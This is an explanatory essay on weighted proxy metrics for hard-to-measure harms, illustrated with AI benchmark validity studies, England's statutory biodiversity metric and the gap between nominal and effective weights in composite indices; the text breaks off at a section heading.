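# Weighted proxy metrics for AI harms that are hard to measure: validity and gaming

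## What is a weighted proxy metric, and why use one for harm?

A weighted proxy metric is a number that people use in place of something they cannot measure directly. Its designer chooses several observable features, scores each one, multiplies the scores by weights and combines the results using a fixed rule. Credit scores and university rankings have this form, as does England's biodiversity metric, which multiplies a habitat's area by scores for its type and condition. Developers and regulators of artificial intelligence (AI) face a similar problem. They want to know how much harm a system does, but much of that harm leaves no evidence that anyone could count.

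Most of the vocabulary comes from psychometrics, the branch of psychology that deals with measurement. A small invented example is enough to introduce it.

### A fitness score for a running club

A running club wants to know how fit its members are. Fitness is the *construct*, the thing the club wants to measure but cannot observe directly. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) describes a construct as an attribute that researchers postulate and assume test performance reflects. The club can observe a member's resting pulse, their time over two kilometres, and how many flights of stairs they climb before stopping. Each of these is an *indicator*, an observable quantity that serves as evidence about the construct. The club scores each indicator from 0 to 10, multiplies each score by a weight, and adds the results.

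| Indicator | Weight | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resting pulse | 0.5 | 6 | 8 |
| Two-kilometre run | 0.3 | 8 | 4 |
| Stairs | 0.2 | 4 | 6 |
| **Fitness score** | | **6.2** | **6.4** |

The total is a *proxy metric* because the club uses it in place of fitness. More precisely, it is a *composite index* because it combines several indicators by a stated rule. The multipliers are its *nominal weights*. If the club had given the run 0.5 and the pulse 0.3, Ana would have scored 6.6 and Ben 5.6, reversing their order with no change in either runner. Somebody has to choose the weights or find data that would help to choose them.

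A sports laboratory can provide such data by putting a runner on a treadmill and recording how much oxygen the body takes up at full effort. This is a *criterion measure*, a more expensive and more direct measurement against which the club can check its score. The club cannot pay to test all eighty members, but it can send ten and compare their scores with the laboratory's figures. In *Measurement in the Age of AI*, a lecture for economists, Dell and Rambachan (2026) recommend the same approach now that AI models produce measurements cheaply. Researchers apply an expensive, credible measure to a modest sample and the cheap one to everything, then estimate the cheap measure's errors from the cases that have both.

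With a single indicator, the club wouldn't have to argue over weights, but it would miss relevant information. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) give the example of an artist with great wealth but a low income, whose socioeconomic status is underestimated when income is the proxy. Adding wealth, education and occupation to the measure fixes this, but then someone has to decide how much each should count.

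### Why harms from AI are hard to count

Counting works well where nearly every case produces a record, as fatal road accidents do. Many harms from AI do not behave like that.

Some harms go unreported. A person who loses savings to a fraudster may be too ashamed to tell the police, and may not know that a chatbot wrote the fraudster's messages. The number of complaints therefore depends on people's willingness to complain as well as on the harm. Other harms are spread so thinly that no victim has much to complain about. If a voice assistant misinterprets speakers of one dialect slightly more often than it does other speakers, and ten million users each lose five seconds a day as a result, together they lose nearly 14,000 hours a day.

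Some harms take years to appear. A hospital that gives trainee radiologists a system for reading scans may discover only ten years later that they read scans poorly without it, and by then the system may have been replaced and its developer may be working on something else. Rare but severe harms, such as a model helping someone to build a biological weapon, may never appear in the record, however long one waits. A catastrophe with a one per cent chance each year has about a 90 per cent chance of not occurring in a given decade, so a clean ten-year record is weak evidence that the risk is small.

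Some harms can be identified only by comparing what happened with what would have happened without the system. US hospitals run programmes that give extra help to patients with complex illnesses, and some use a model to pick the patients. Jacobs and Wallach discuss a study by Obermeyer and colleagues of one such model, which ranked patients by their predicted cost of care. Only 18 per cent of the patients it selected were Black, although Black patients in the US have worse health on the whole. When the model passed over a sick patient, there was no event to record. To count the harm, we would need to know which patients a better rule would have enrolled and how they would have fared.

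Because these harms are hard to measure directly, researchers measure something easier to observe. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) collects 791 measures of ethical qualities of AI systems from 257 papers, nearly all from 2023 or earlier. It distinguishes hazards, in which a property of a system leaves its expected range and could lead to harm, from harms, which are the bad experiences people then have. One of the measures, the HONEST score, is the proportion of a model's sentence completions that contain offensive content. It measures a hazard, but not what people experience when they read those completions. Rismani and colleagues found no case in the collection where anyone had traced a measurement of a single component, such as the data or the model, to a harm that users experienced. Only 213 of the measures, about 27 per cent, came with an explicit criterion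 for interpreting them.

A weighted index is useful because there are many observable hazards, each bearing on only part of the harm. Anyone who decides whether to release a system has to weigh them against each other somehow, and a written rule at least lets others see and dispute the weighing. The danger is that people come to treat the total as the harm itself. Psychologists met this problem early. Cronbach and Meehl quote professional recommendations according to which it is usually unwarranted to equate any single criterion measure, or any composite, with what one is trying to measure.

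### Reliability and the evidence for validity

Two different things can go wrong with a measurement, and a short formula separates them:

measured score = true value + bias + random error

Random error differs from one reading to the next, so averaging reduces it. If single readings have a standard deviation of one point, the mean of 25 independent readings has a standard deviation of a fifth of a point. Averaging does not reduce systematic error, or bias. *Reliability* is the extent to which repeated measurements agree when the construct has not changed, so random error lowers it. A stopwatch that always starts two seconds late is perfectly reliable, because its error is the same every time. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a paper on language models as judges of other models' outputs, explains that systematic error is a matter of validity.

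Jacobs and Wallach give an example of poor reliability. Some American school districts rate teachers using a statistical model of changes in their pupils' test scores. One New York teacher with more than 26 years of experience scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next, though his teaching can hardly have changed that much. Language models' scores often vary in this way when the prompt is reworded. *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI* (2025) uses prompt wording as its example of a reliability problem.

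*Validity* is how well the evidence supports treating a score as a measure of the construct for a given use. Researchers gather that evidence in several ways, none of which is enough alone.

**Content evidence** concerns coverage. An index of a chatbot's harm that scores only offensive language leaves out bad medical advice. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, Messick calls this fault construct underrepresentation. He calls the opposite fault construct-irrelevant variance, in which scores also vary for reasons unrelated to what the test is meant to measure. A mathematics test written in difficult prose has this fault because poor reading lowers some students' marks.

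**Criterion evidence** comes from comparing the score with a criterion measure taken at the same time or later. For AI, people usually care about the later comparison, which *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) describes as testing whether an evaluation score predicts performance in real deployment. The criterion itself can be poor. Cronbach and Meehl recall that people first judged thermometers by whether they agreed with the feeling of hot and cold. Thermometers then proved steadier than touch and fitted physical theory better, and they replaced touch as the criterion. Something similar could happen to an index of harm that its designers first check against human reviewers' opinions, but they would have to show that the index was the better measure.

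**Convergent evidence** is agreement with other measures of the same construct, and **discriminant evidence** is the absence of strong agreement with measures of different constructs. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of an invented test, X, that a psychologist proposes as a measure of proneness to anxiety. X correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear they have failed an exam. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for no linear relation.) Ambitious students might sweat too, so X could instead measure academic aspiration. Further studies then find correlations of 0.45 with friends' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, and almost no correlation with social class or vocational aims. These results rule out aspiration as the explanation and support anxiety.

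They also show how to put rough numbers on the result. The square of a correlation gives the share of variance that two measures have in common. For example, a test might be meant to measure creativity, defined as independent of knowledge. If the test correlates 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge, at least 16 per cent of its reliable variance has nothing to do with creativity. If it also correlates 0.60 with a laboratory puzzle that needs some creativity, 36 per cent is a lower bound on the creative part, though a tentative one because the test and puzzle might share some irrelevant ingredient. The creative share then lies between 36 and 84 per cent, which is a wide range but more informative than declaring that the test "is valid".

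Current AI measurements often fail checks of this sort or never undergo them. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, which are sets of test questions with a scoring rule. They dropped eight benchmarks that had too little spread between models or formatting problems, then compared how the remaining 48 ranked the models. Rankings from benchmarks for the same safety concept, such as bias or the refusal of harmful requests, often correlated weakly, and some correlated negatively. They do not conclude that the benchmarks are badly made, because a word like "bias" may cover several separate things. The indicators in a composite also don't always need to agree. The paper mentions the Apgar score for newborn babies, which combines five signs that need not correlate.

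The problem they found with BBQ, a question set that developers use to test for social bias, is harder to excuse. A typical item states that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model may answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly. Model rankings by BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with rankings on reasoning benchmarks than with rankings on other bias benchmarks, and the difference in correlation averaged 0.15 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). According to Desai and colleagues, BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report when they release a model.

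Agreement can also be misleading. Dell and Rambachan warn that AI models with similar architectures and training data tend to make the same mistakes, so two of them may agree on a label because they share a bias. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites a review by Bean and colleagues of 445 language model benchmarks, slightly under half of which were published without any reported validation. More than half used a contested definition of the concept they were meant to measure, or didn't define it.

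### Describing, comparing and setting a target

All of this evidence concerns what people infer from a score. Cronbach and Meehl wrote, "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." Messick extended validity to cover actions based on a score as well as interpretations of it, so each applied use needs its own evidence that the score is relevant and useful there. Some measurement theorists object that this conflates what a score means with whether it is wise to act on it. For a harm index, this dispute makes little practical difference, because both questions need an answer before anyone relies on the number.

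People mainly use a metric to describe a situation, compare options, or set a target by attaching a reward or permission to it. The running club might report that the average score of its eighty members rose over the winter. Random errors largely cancel in such an average, so a fairly crude index is enough. Choosing between Ana and Ben for one place in a relay team requires a more precise score. They are 0.2 points apart, and if a member's score moves by half a point from one day to the next, that gap doesn't show which of them is the better choice.

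More readings would fix that, but they would not fix a bias that differs between the things being compared. For example, the cost of care measures what a health system spends on its patients quite accurately, but it fails as a basis for comparing how much care two patients need. Black and white patients with comparable past needs had very different past costs, which reflected unequal access to care. Checking the spending figures for accuracy would not have revealed this.

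If the club starts awarding its marathon places to the highest scorers, a member who lies down for twenty minutes before the pulse reading will gain points but no fitness. This is *gaming*, which means raising a score without improving the construct, whether or not anyone breaks a rule. According to Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Several distinct mechanisms can cause this.

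Evidence from the other two uses cannot rule this out, because the people measured had no reason to raise their scores. The ten members who went to the laboratory arrived with their ordinary pulses. Dell and Rambachan (2026) argue more generally in *Construct Validity* that a measure researchers have validated as a passive description may lose its validity once decisions depend on it and people adjust. This can happen even with height. Jacobs and Wallach cite a study of dating websites in which both men and women overstated their height. Men did so more often and by more, so the error was no longer random and differed by sex.

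One can check for this weakness before a metric becomes a target. Cronbach and Meehl describe experiments in which the same people took a test twice, once told to answer truthfully and once told to look good to an employer. A large shift between the two sets of answers limits how the scores can be interpreted. They also discuss a distinction that the psychometrician Harold Gulliksen drew about coaching. If coaching improves a pupil's schoolwork as well as their test marks, the test has remained a valid measure of intellectual functioning, but if only the marks rise, it has not.

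## Does an area-and-condition index track the wildlife it stands for?

Since February 2024, most developers in England have had to show that their project will increase biodiversity by at least 10 per cent. Nobody can count every living thing on a building site, so the law prescribes the statutory biodiversity metric, an index that combines habitat area, type and condition. Ecologists call this kind of index an *area-condition metric*. *A globally influential area-condition metric is a poor proxy for invertebrate biodiversity* (Duffus, Atkins and colleagues, 2025) lists derivatives in Singapore, Sweden, Saudi Arabia, India and elsewhere. Ecologists have compared the metric's scores with records of plants, birds, butterflies and ground invertebrates, and others have tested whether surveyors agree on the scores.

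### How a field becomes a number of units

The Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs, or Defra, publishes the rules. According to Defra's *The Statutory Biodiversity Metric User Guide* (2024), last updated in June 2026, an ecologist divides the land into parcels that each have one habitat type and one condition. A spreadsheet tool then calculates the value of each parcel in biodiversity units:

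units = area in hectares × distinctiveness × condition × strategic significance

| Factor | Meaning | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Distinctiveness | How rare, species-rich and protected the habitat type is | Very low 0, low 2, medium 4, high 6, very high 8 |
| Condition | The state of this parcel relative to the ecological optimum for its type | Poor 1, moderate 2, good 3 |
| Strategic significance | Whether the habitat and its location fit the local plan for nature | Low 1, medium 1.10, high 1.15 |

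Once the ecologist names the habitat, the tool fills in the distinctiveness score. The condition score requires a field visit and a checklist, and ecologists can award an intermediate 1.5 or 2.5 if they justify it. Leaving strategic significance aside, a hectare of the most distinctive habitat in good condition is worth 24 units, compared with 2 for a hectare of low-distinctiveness habitat in poor condition. Hedgerows and watercourses have their own units, which cannot be added to the area units, and the 10 per cent requirement applies to each type of unit separately.

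Specialists at Natural England, the government's adviser on nature, sorted the habitats into distinctiveness bands. Natural England's *The Biodiversity Metric 4.0 Technical Annex 2* (2023), written for the version just before the statutory one, gives their criteria: how much of a habitat remains in England, how much of that lies in protected sites, whether the UK lists it as a priority and how threatened it is in Europe. They rated blanket bog very high, mixed scrub medium and temporary grass low.

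The general design is older than the English scheme. In 2003 Parkes and colleagues published habitat hectares, an Australian method that scores native vegetation against a benchmark for its type and multiplies the score by area.

Habitat that a developer promises to create is less valuable than habitat that already exists, because the work may fail and will take time. The English tool therefore applies three more multipliers to new or improved habitat. They reflect how difficult the habitat is to create or enhance, how long it takes to reach its target condition, and how far it is from the damage. The distance multiplier is 1 for land in the same planning authority or natural region as the damage, 0.75 for a neighbouring one and 0.5 for anywhere farther away.

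Suppose a developer wants to build over two hectares of modified grassland, a low-distinctiveness habitat, in poor condition. The grassland is worth 2 (hectares) × 2 (distinctiveness) × 1 (condition) = 4 units, so with the 10 per cent gain the developer must provide 4.4 units. Defra's trading rules, which restrict which habitats can replace others, allow the developer to create neutral grassland, a medium-distinctiveness habitat. In good condition, this scores 4 × 3 = 12 units a hectare. If it takes ten years to reach that condition and loses 3.5 per cent of its value for each year of waiting, it counts for 12 × 0.965¹⁰, or about 8.4 units a hectare. The developer then needs 4.4 ÷ 8.4, or about 0.52 hectares.

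The ten years and the 3.5 per cent are illustrative, because the tool sets the time discount for each habitat automatically. The example also leaves out the discount for difficulty and assumes that the receiving land is nearby and initially worth zero units. If the new grassland replaced a cereal field worth 2 units a hectare, each hectare would add only 6.4 units and the developer would need about 0.69 hectares. If the land were initially worth zero units but the distance multiplier were 0.5, the developer would need a little over one hectare.

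In each of these versions the developer replaces two hectares of habitat with a smaller area and records a 10 per cent gain. This happens in practice too. *No consistent relationship found between habitat scores determined using the Biodiversity Metric* (Hawkins, zu Ermgassen and colleagues, 2022) cites an earlier study of councils that adopted the scheme before it became compulsory. The developments in that study reported a 20 per cent increase in biodiversity by the metric and a 34 per cent loss of non-urban open green space.

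Whether such an exchange is good for wildlife depends on whether a hectare of good neutral grassland is worth six times as much as a hectare of poor modified grassland. In its guide, Defra calls the units "a proxy for biodiversity" and asks users to treat them as relative values. But developers exchange them at a fixed rate, so the size of the difference between two habitats matters as well as which habitat scores higher.

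### Plants, birds and butterflies

*England's statutory biodiversity metric enhances plant, but not bird nor butterfly, biodiversity* (Marshall, Wade and colleagues, 2024) tested the metric at 24 sites where long-running monitoring schemes and experiments had already recorded species. One of the team, Jo Treweek, had helped devise the metric. The team visited the sites in 2022, scored the habitats and matched the scores to the species records. Because they set the area to one hectare and strategic significance to 1 throughout, they tested only distinctiveness multiplied by condition. Scores ranged from 2 to 24.

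Not every site had records for every group. Plant surveyors listed the species in small plots, mostly two metres square, while bird and butterfly surveyors walked the same routes, or transects, every year. Marshall and colleagues used the five most recent years of records from each route.

| Group | Sites | Records | Change in number of species per extra unit | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plants | 23 | 1,004 plots | 1 per cent more | 0.006 |
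| Birds | 8 | 40 (8 transects, 5 years) | No change | 0.95 |
| Butterflies | 13 | 65 (13 transects, 5 years) | 1 per cent fewer | 0.65 |

The p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no relation, and researchers conventionally call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05. The units tracked three of the four plant measures. Habitats with more units had more plant species, and those species tended to have smaller national ranges and to have declined more. The fourth measure, the number of officially threatened plant species, did not rise with the units.

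All three plant effects were small. An increase from 2 to 12 units a hectare, such as from poor modified grassland to good neutral grassland, goes with about 10 per cent more plant species, or roughly one extra species per plot. The plants' average range would shrink by about 160 ten-kilometre mapping squares, compared with averages in the data of 936 to 2,797 squares. On a relative scale, six times as many units need not mean six times as many species, but one extra species per plot is modest support for letting one hectare of the better grassland replace six of the poorer.

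The agreement with plants is also partly built in, because ecologists identify habitats largely by their plants, and some grassland condition checks include a minimum number of plant species. Marshall and colleagues expected a close relationship because the criteria for distinctiveness overlap with data on plant ranges. This agreement is therefore weaker convergent evidence than agreement between independent measures would be.

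For birds and butterflies, none of the ten measures was significantly related to the units. There are good ecological reasons to expect this. The condition checks do not cover the supply of flowers, which strongly affects insects that feed on them. Birds and butterflies also use several habitats and the edges between them, but ecologists score each parcel largely on its own.

There is also a statistical reason, which weakens the contrast between plants and animals in the paper's title. The bird data come from only eight sites, and walking the same route for five years does not make it five separate sites. A rough 95 per cent interval, calculated from the published standard error, runs from 8 per cent fewer bird species per unit to 8 per cent more. For butterflies, the interval runs from about 5 per cent fewer to 3 per cent more. The plant effect of 1 per cent lies well inside both, so the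 data cannot show that the metric works any worse for birds than for plants. Marshall and colleagues acknowledge that they had less power to detect trends in the animals, and note that the bird relationships at least ran in the expected directions. None of the bird transects was in poor condition overall, which narrowed the comparison further.

They found that the scoring rules undervalue particular habitats. Defra fixes the condition score of cropland at 1, whatever the field is like. Researchers have grown wheat without herbicide on part of Rothamsted's Broadbalk experiment since 1968, and those plots were the only ones in the study with more than one plant species on the national Red List of threatened species. They contained shepherd's needle and corn buttercup. Bracken also has a fixed score of 1, but the bracken plots averaged 13.9 plant species, the same as neutral grassland.

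The condition checklists have a related fault. They come from a scheme for farmland, and some criteria describe what a farmer would want. A grassland loses marks if creeping thistle, stinging nettle and other "undesirable" plants cover 5 per cent or more of it, although pollinators and several endangered insects depend on those plants. This is construct-irrelevant variance in Messick's sense, because the score partly reflects agricultural tidiness.

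Marshall and colleagues also question the even spacing of the scores. They suggest distinctiveness scores of 2, 4, 8 and 16 and condition scores of 1, 2 and 4, which would make the rarest habitats much harder to replace. This would also raise good neutral grassland from 12 units a hectare to 16, so the developer in the worked example would need even less of it, about 0.39 hectares. The change would therefore protect the best habitats but let developers replace poor ones with a smaller area of good habitat.

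Most of the 24 sites were nature reserves or had other strong protection, unlike the fields people usually build on. Hawkins and colleagues studied more typical land, using 110 patches of cropland, grassland and woodland from real planning applications, nearly all in southern England. Consultants had assessed these patches with an older version of the metric, Metric 2.0. The researchers counted the species of conservation concern that the consultants or local records centres had found in each patch. After allowing for area and council, they found no significant relation between this count and distinctiveness (p = 0.315). Condition was significantly related to the count (p = 0.026), but in an unexpected direction, with tentative signs that "fairly poor" patches had the most such species.

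The criterion measure in that study, the count of species, is also flawed because it depends heavily on whether someone has gone to look. In 61 per cent of patches the consultants found more protected species than the records centre had on file, and they found fewer in only 8 per cent. Hawkins and colleagues call their work preliminary and add that many of the species are mobile or seasonal, so a patch may matter to an animal that nobody saw there.

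### Ground invertebrates

Beetles, spiders, woodlice and other small ground-dwelling animals should be a fairer test than birds, because they move less and respond to conditions within a single field. Duffus and colleagues surveyed 14 parcels in 2022 and 22 others in 2023, nearly all grassland, in Oxfordshire and neighbouring counties. They scored each parcel by the official method but left out its area, so the score was distinctiveness multiplied by condition.

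The team sampled the animals with pitfall traps, cups set into the ground to catch passing invertebrates. In 2022 the traps ran for four weeks in August and September, and the team counted the catch and identified the ground beetles by species. In 2023 they ran improved traps for a week in each of May, June and August, and a commercial laboratory identified the animals from their DNA. After removing groups that pitfall traps do not target and DNA sequences that the laboratory could not match to a species, they had 145 species to analyse.

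| Survey | What they compared with the score | z | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| August–September 2022 | Number of animals | −0.86 | 0.39 |
| May 2023 | Number of animals | 1.86 | 0.06 |
| June 2023 | Number of animals | 0.99 | 0.32 |
| August 2023 | Number of animals | 0.16 | 0.88 |
| August–September 2022 | Ground beetle species | −1.28 | 0.20 |
| All months, 2023 | All ground invertebrate species | 0.53 | 0.59 |

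Here z is the estimated slope divided by its standard error, so a positive value means more invertebrates in higher-scoring parcels. None of the six values passes the significance threshold of about 1.96 in either direction. The team also analysed the number of species separately for spiders, ground beetles, rove beetles, springtails, and slugs and snails, and found no significant relationship with parcel score in any group.

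The May result comes close to significance. But if there were no real relation, four independent tests of abundance would still produce at least one p-value of 0.06 or lower about 22 per cent of the time, so a single near miss is unremarkable. However, all three slopes from 2023, the year with better traps and a wider range of habitats, were positive. The result is compatible with no relation or with a weak one that shows up more clearly in spring.

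The other comparisons had similar results. Invertebrate communities from habitats with different distinctiveness scores overlapped almost completely, apart from some separation in August. The team also made 13 records of seven nationally scarce species, in parcels that ranged from low to very high distinctiveness and from poor to good condition.

### What so few parcels can show

A non-significant result is compatible with no relation, but it may also be compatible with a useful one. As a rough guide, if the parcels were independent and the test were an ordinary correlation, a study of 22 parcels would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true correlation of about 0.57. For the same chance, the correlation would have to be about 0.69 with 14 parcels and about 0.85 with the eight bird sites in Marshall's study. Duffus's parcels came from only five landholdings each year, which may have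 reduced the power further. Duffus and colleagues say their sample was too small to be confident of detecting effects as small as those their models estimated.

So the study cannot show that the metric is unrelated to invertebrates. Duffus and colleagues argue that this limitation matters less than it seems, because people use the metric to judge one site at a time. If its levels represented real differences in biodiversity, those differences should show up even in a small sample of sites.

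For that use of the metric, the argument is persuasive. Suppose the true correlation between score and number of species is 0.4, which a study of 22 parcels could easily fail to detect. If both quantities are normally distributed, the higher-scoring of two fields has more species only about 63 per cent of the time. Even with a correlation of 0.57, it does so only about 69 per cent of the time. A correlation too weak for this study to detect reliably would therefore be too weak for a planner to rely on when choosing between two fields, though it might be strong enough to describe the average of several thousand.

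The variation among parcels is stronger evidence than the lack of a significant slope, because it does not depend on a significance test. Some grasslands of low and medium distinctiveness had more invertebrate species and individuals than grasslands of very high distinctiveness. A developer who builds on such a field owes few units for it, although it may be among the richer fields for invertebrates.

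Part of this variation must come from the traps. They catch animals that happen to be moving, so a warm week or an active species raises the count, and this noise in the counts lowers any correlation with them. The communities also changed considerably between May and August. A longer survey might have found a clearer relation, which is a reason to treat the correlations as lower limits.

Two larger gaps remain. Marshall and Duffus both took area out of their comparisons, so neither tested the trade of area for quality that the worked example depends on. Like Hawkins, they also compared different places, and an index that tracks differences in wildlife between places may still fail to track the change when someone improves a particular field.

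### How random errors produce false gains

These comparisons assume the condition score is correct, but ecologists assign it by judgement. *England's statutory biodiversity metric offers lessons in ensuring metrics for nature markets* (Salamanca Leon, Hallman and colleagues, 2025), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, examines the effect of errors in that judgement. Even random errors do not cancel out over many parcels when the metric is used to calculate percentage changes.

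Suppose a parcel is in good condition (score 3) and stays that way. Surveyors assess it once before the development and once after. Each time, they mistakenly rate it moderate (score 2) with probability *p*, independently of the other assessment.

| First survey | Second survey | Probability | Recorded change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | (1 − p)² | 0 |
| Moderate | Good | p(1 − p) | +1/2 |
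| Good | Moderate | p(1 − p) | −1/3 |
| Moderate | Moderate | p² | 0 |

A mistaken rise is exactly as likely as a mistaken fall, but the rise is larger because the tool divides it by the lower baseline. The average recorded gain is therefore

p(1 − p) × (1/2 − 1/3) = p(1 − p)/6

An error rate of 20 per cent gives an average false gain of 2.7 per cent. The highest possible average is 4.2 per cent, at an error rate of 50 per cent, so one-level errors on good habitat cannot produce an average false gain of 10 per cent.

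Two-level errors can raise the score enough to meet the legal requirement with no change in the habitat. If a surveyor first records a good parcel as poor and later gets it right, the score triples, a gain of 200 per cent. The opposite sequence gives a loss of 67 per cent. The average of the two is a gain of 67 per cent, compared with about 8 per cent for a pair of one-level errors. When half of all errors are by two levels, an overall error rate of 50 per cent gives an average false gain of about 22 per cent, and a rate of about 15 per cent is enough to meet the requirement.

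One-level errors matter more when a habitat's true condition is poor, because they turn a score of 1 into 2. The average false gain is then p(1 − p)/2, which can reach 12.5 per cent. But when a parcel truly improves from poor to good, errors make the recorded gain too small on average.

Salamanca Leon and colleagues got their results by simulating 10,000 parcels for each scenario and error rate. To find realistic error rates, they gave an online test to 155 ecologists who did biodiversity assessments or were likely to. Each ecologist saw videos and photographs of four habitats, with a good or poor example of each chosen at random, and answered questions from the official checklists. An ecologist with 18 years' experience provided the answer key, and other experts checked it.

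The ecologists were much better at recognising poor grassland and woodland than good. For good neutral grassland, the estimated probability of answering either "good" or "moderate" was only 53 per cent, which implies that nearly half of the assessments rated it poor, two levels too low. For good modified grassland, the figure was 74 per cent. Training, a graduate education and years of experience made no significant difference. When the team put the test's error rates into the simulation, both types of grassland showed an average false gain of more than 10 per cent where good habitat had stayed good. Poor habitat that had stayed poor showed false gains below 10 per cent.

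These figures probably exaggerate what happens in the field. Many participants answered "don't know" to at least one question, usually because they felt they needed to visit the site, and photographs leave out much that a visitor would see. The answer key is also uncertain. The experts could not agree whether the "good" scrub was good or moderate, so the researchers accepted either. On one criterion for good neutral grassland, only 8 per cent of participants gave the expected answer. When so many people disagree with the key in the same way, their answers look more like a shared interpretation than random error. The simulation draws a new error for each visit, but a surveyor who misjudges a field in the same way both times records no change.

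The size of the false gain also depends on how people combine the parcels, because it arises from calculating a percentage for each parcel and then averaging the percentages. For habitat that has not changed, errors in the units cancel on average, because a parcel gains a given number of units as often as it loses them. With independent one-level errors at a rate of 20 per cent, adding up the units from ten equal parcels before calculating the percentage reduces the expected false gain from 2.7 to about 0.2 per cent for good habitat, and from 8 to about 1.1 per cent for poor habitat. The problem is therefore most serious for a development with one large habitat, or for anyone who judges progress parcel by parcel.

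The researchers also interviewed 21 of the participants, who described shortages of time and training and having to do assessments outside the best season for plants. Some criticised a criterion for scrub and neutral grassland, that the parcel is "a good example of its habitat type". Two competent ecologists could easily disagree about that, and more specific wording would reduce the error before it entered the calculation.

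## What do the weights in an index really do?

In an index that adds up its weighted indicators, the weights set an exchange rate between them. If a running club gives the pulse score a weight of 0.5 and the stairs score a weight of 0.2, a member who loses one point on the pulse needs two and a half more points on the stairs to keep the same total. Most members will assume these weights mean that the pulse matters two and a half times as much, but how far each indicator decides who comes top also depends on the members' scores.

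If every member climbs the same number of stairs, stairs add the same amount to everyone's total, so no weight on stairs can change anyone's rank.

### Equal weights, unequal influence

Take an index that adds two uncorrelated indicators, each with a weight of one half. Scores on the first have a variance of 9 and scores on the second a variance of 1. The variance of the index is the sum of the two variances, each multiplied by the square of its weight:

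variance of index = (½)² × 9 + (½)² × 1 = 2.25 + 0.25 = 2.5

The first indicator accounts for 2.25 ÷ 2.5, or 90 per cent, of the variation in the index. This is its *effective weight*, although its nominal weight is 50 per cent.

A designer can remove this effect by standardising the indicators, which means dividing each by its standard deviation. Many designers instead rescale every indicator to run from 0 to 1, which gives them equal ranges but not equal variances. Standardising makes it harder to compare one year's index with the next, because the standard deviations change from year to year. Even after standardising, an indicator with twice the weight of another contributes four times as much variance if the two are uncorrelated, because the index's variance depends on the squares of the weights.

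Correlation complicates matters further. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2013), in *Ratings and rankings*, imagine a university dean who wants publications, teaching and administrative work to count equally. She standardises the three scores and gives each a weight of one third. Teaching and administration correlate 0.7 with each other, while publications correlate with neither. The squared correlation of each indicator with the index is then:

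publications: 1 ÷ (3 + 2 × 0.7) ≈ 0.23

teaching, and likewise administration: (1 + 0.7)² ÷ (3 + 2 × 0.7) ≈ 0.66

The formula gives teaching, administration and publications equal weights, but a lecturer with a high teaching score probably has a high administration score too, so teaching predicts the total almost three times as well as publications do. A researcher on the dean's staff could reasonably complain that the formula undervalues research.

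The three figures add up to more than 1 because teaching and administration partly explain the same variation. An older definition of effective weight, from psychometrics, avoids the overlap by dividing each weighted indicator's covariance with the index by the index's variance. In the dean's case this gives 0.23, 0.39 and 0.39, which add up to 1 apart from rounding. But this definition can produce negative values, which make no sense as shares.

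Paruolo and colleagues therefore prefer the *correlation ratio*, which the statistician Karl Pearson introduced in 1905. To estimate it, they plot the index against one indicator, fit a smooth curve through the points and divide the variance of the curve's values by the variance of the index. The result estimates the proportion by which the index's variance would fall, on average, if that indicator were fixed. When the curve is a straight line, the correlation ratio equals the squared correlation.

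### Stated and effective weights in six published indices

Paruolo and colleagues applied this measure to six indices, including two successive versions of the United Nations' Human Development Index. The table compares weights and influence for the 2009 version and for the 2008 university ranking by the *Times Higher Education Supplement*. Its last column rescales the correlation ratios to add up to 100 per cent within each index, apart from rounding.

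| Indicator | Nominal weight | Correlation ratio | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Human Development Index, 2009** | | | |
| Life expectancy | 33% | 0.80 | 25% |
| Adult literacy | 22% | 0.78 | 24% |
| Enrolment in education | 11% | 0.81 | 25% |
| Income per person | 33% | 0.84 | 26% |
| **University ranking, 2008** | | | |
| Opinion of academics | 40% | 0.81 | 36% |
| Opinion of employers | 10% | 0.54 | 24% |
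| Teachers per student | 20% | 0.21 | 9% |
| Citations per academic | 20% | 0.38 | 17% |
| Overseas staff | 5% | 0.12 | 5% |
| Overseas students | 5% | 0.16 | 7% |

In the Human Development Index, income had three times the weight of school enrolment but almost the same influence. Correlations between the four indicators ranged from 0.70 to 0.81, so they ranked countries similarly. Paruolo and colleagues call such weights "little more than cosmetic". In the university ranking, the two opinion surveys together had half the total weight and about 60 per cent of the influence. The number of teachers per student, which was meant to represent teaching, had less than half the influence its weight suggested.

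The Sustainable Society Index had the largest gap between stated weights and correlation ratios. Two of its five components, the sustainable use of resources and a "sustainable world", had equal weights but correlation ratios of 0.64 and 0.06. Some of the components were strongly negatively correlated, so a country's gains on one tended to cancel its losses on another. The 2010 Human Development Index came closest to its stated weights. Its three components were equally weighted, and their ratios ranged from 0.84 to 0.90.

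Some of the divergence between weights and influence arises because the researchers compared ratios of weights with ratios of variances, which depend on the squares of the weights. Two uncorrelated, standardised indicators with weights of 2 and 1 would look mismatched because their influence would differ by a factor of four. This cannot explain the divergence in the 2009 Human Development Index, where influence was more equal than the weights.

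A component can matter even when its effective weight is low. If every hospital in a country cleans its wards properly, a hygiene score will not affect the ranking of hospitals, but hygiene still matters. Nominal weights that hardly affect a ranking may also matter a great deal to someone trying to rise in it. In the 2009 index, a country that raised its enrolment score by 0.1 and changed nothing else gained 0.011 points, while the same rise in its life expectancy score added 0.033, so the weights could influence where a government directed its effort.

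### Why new weights often fail

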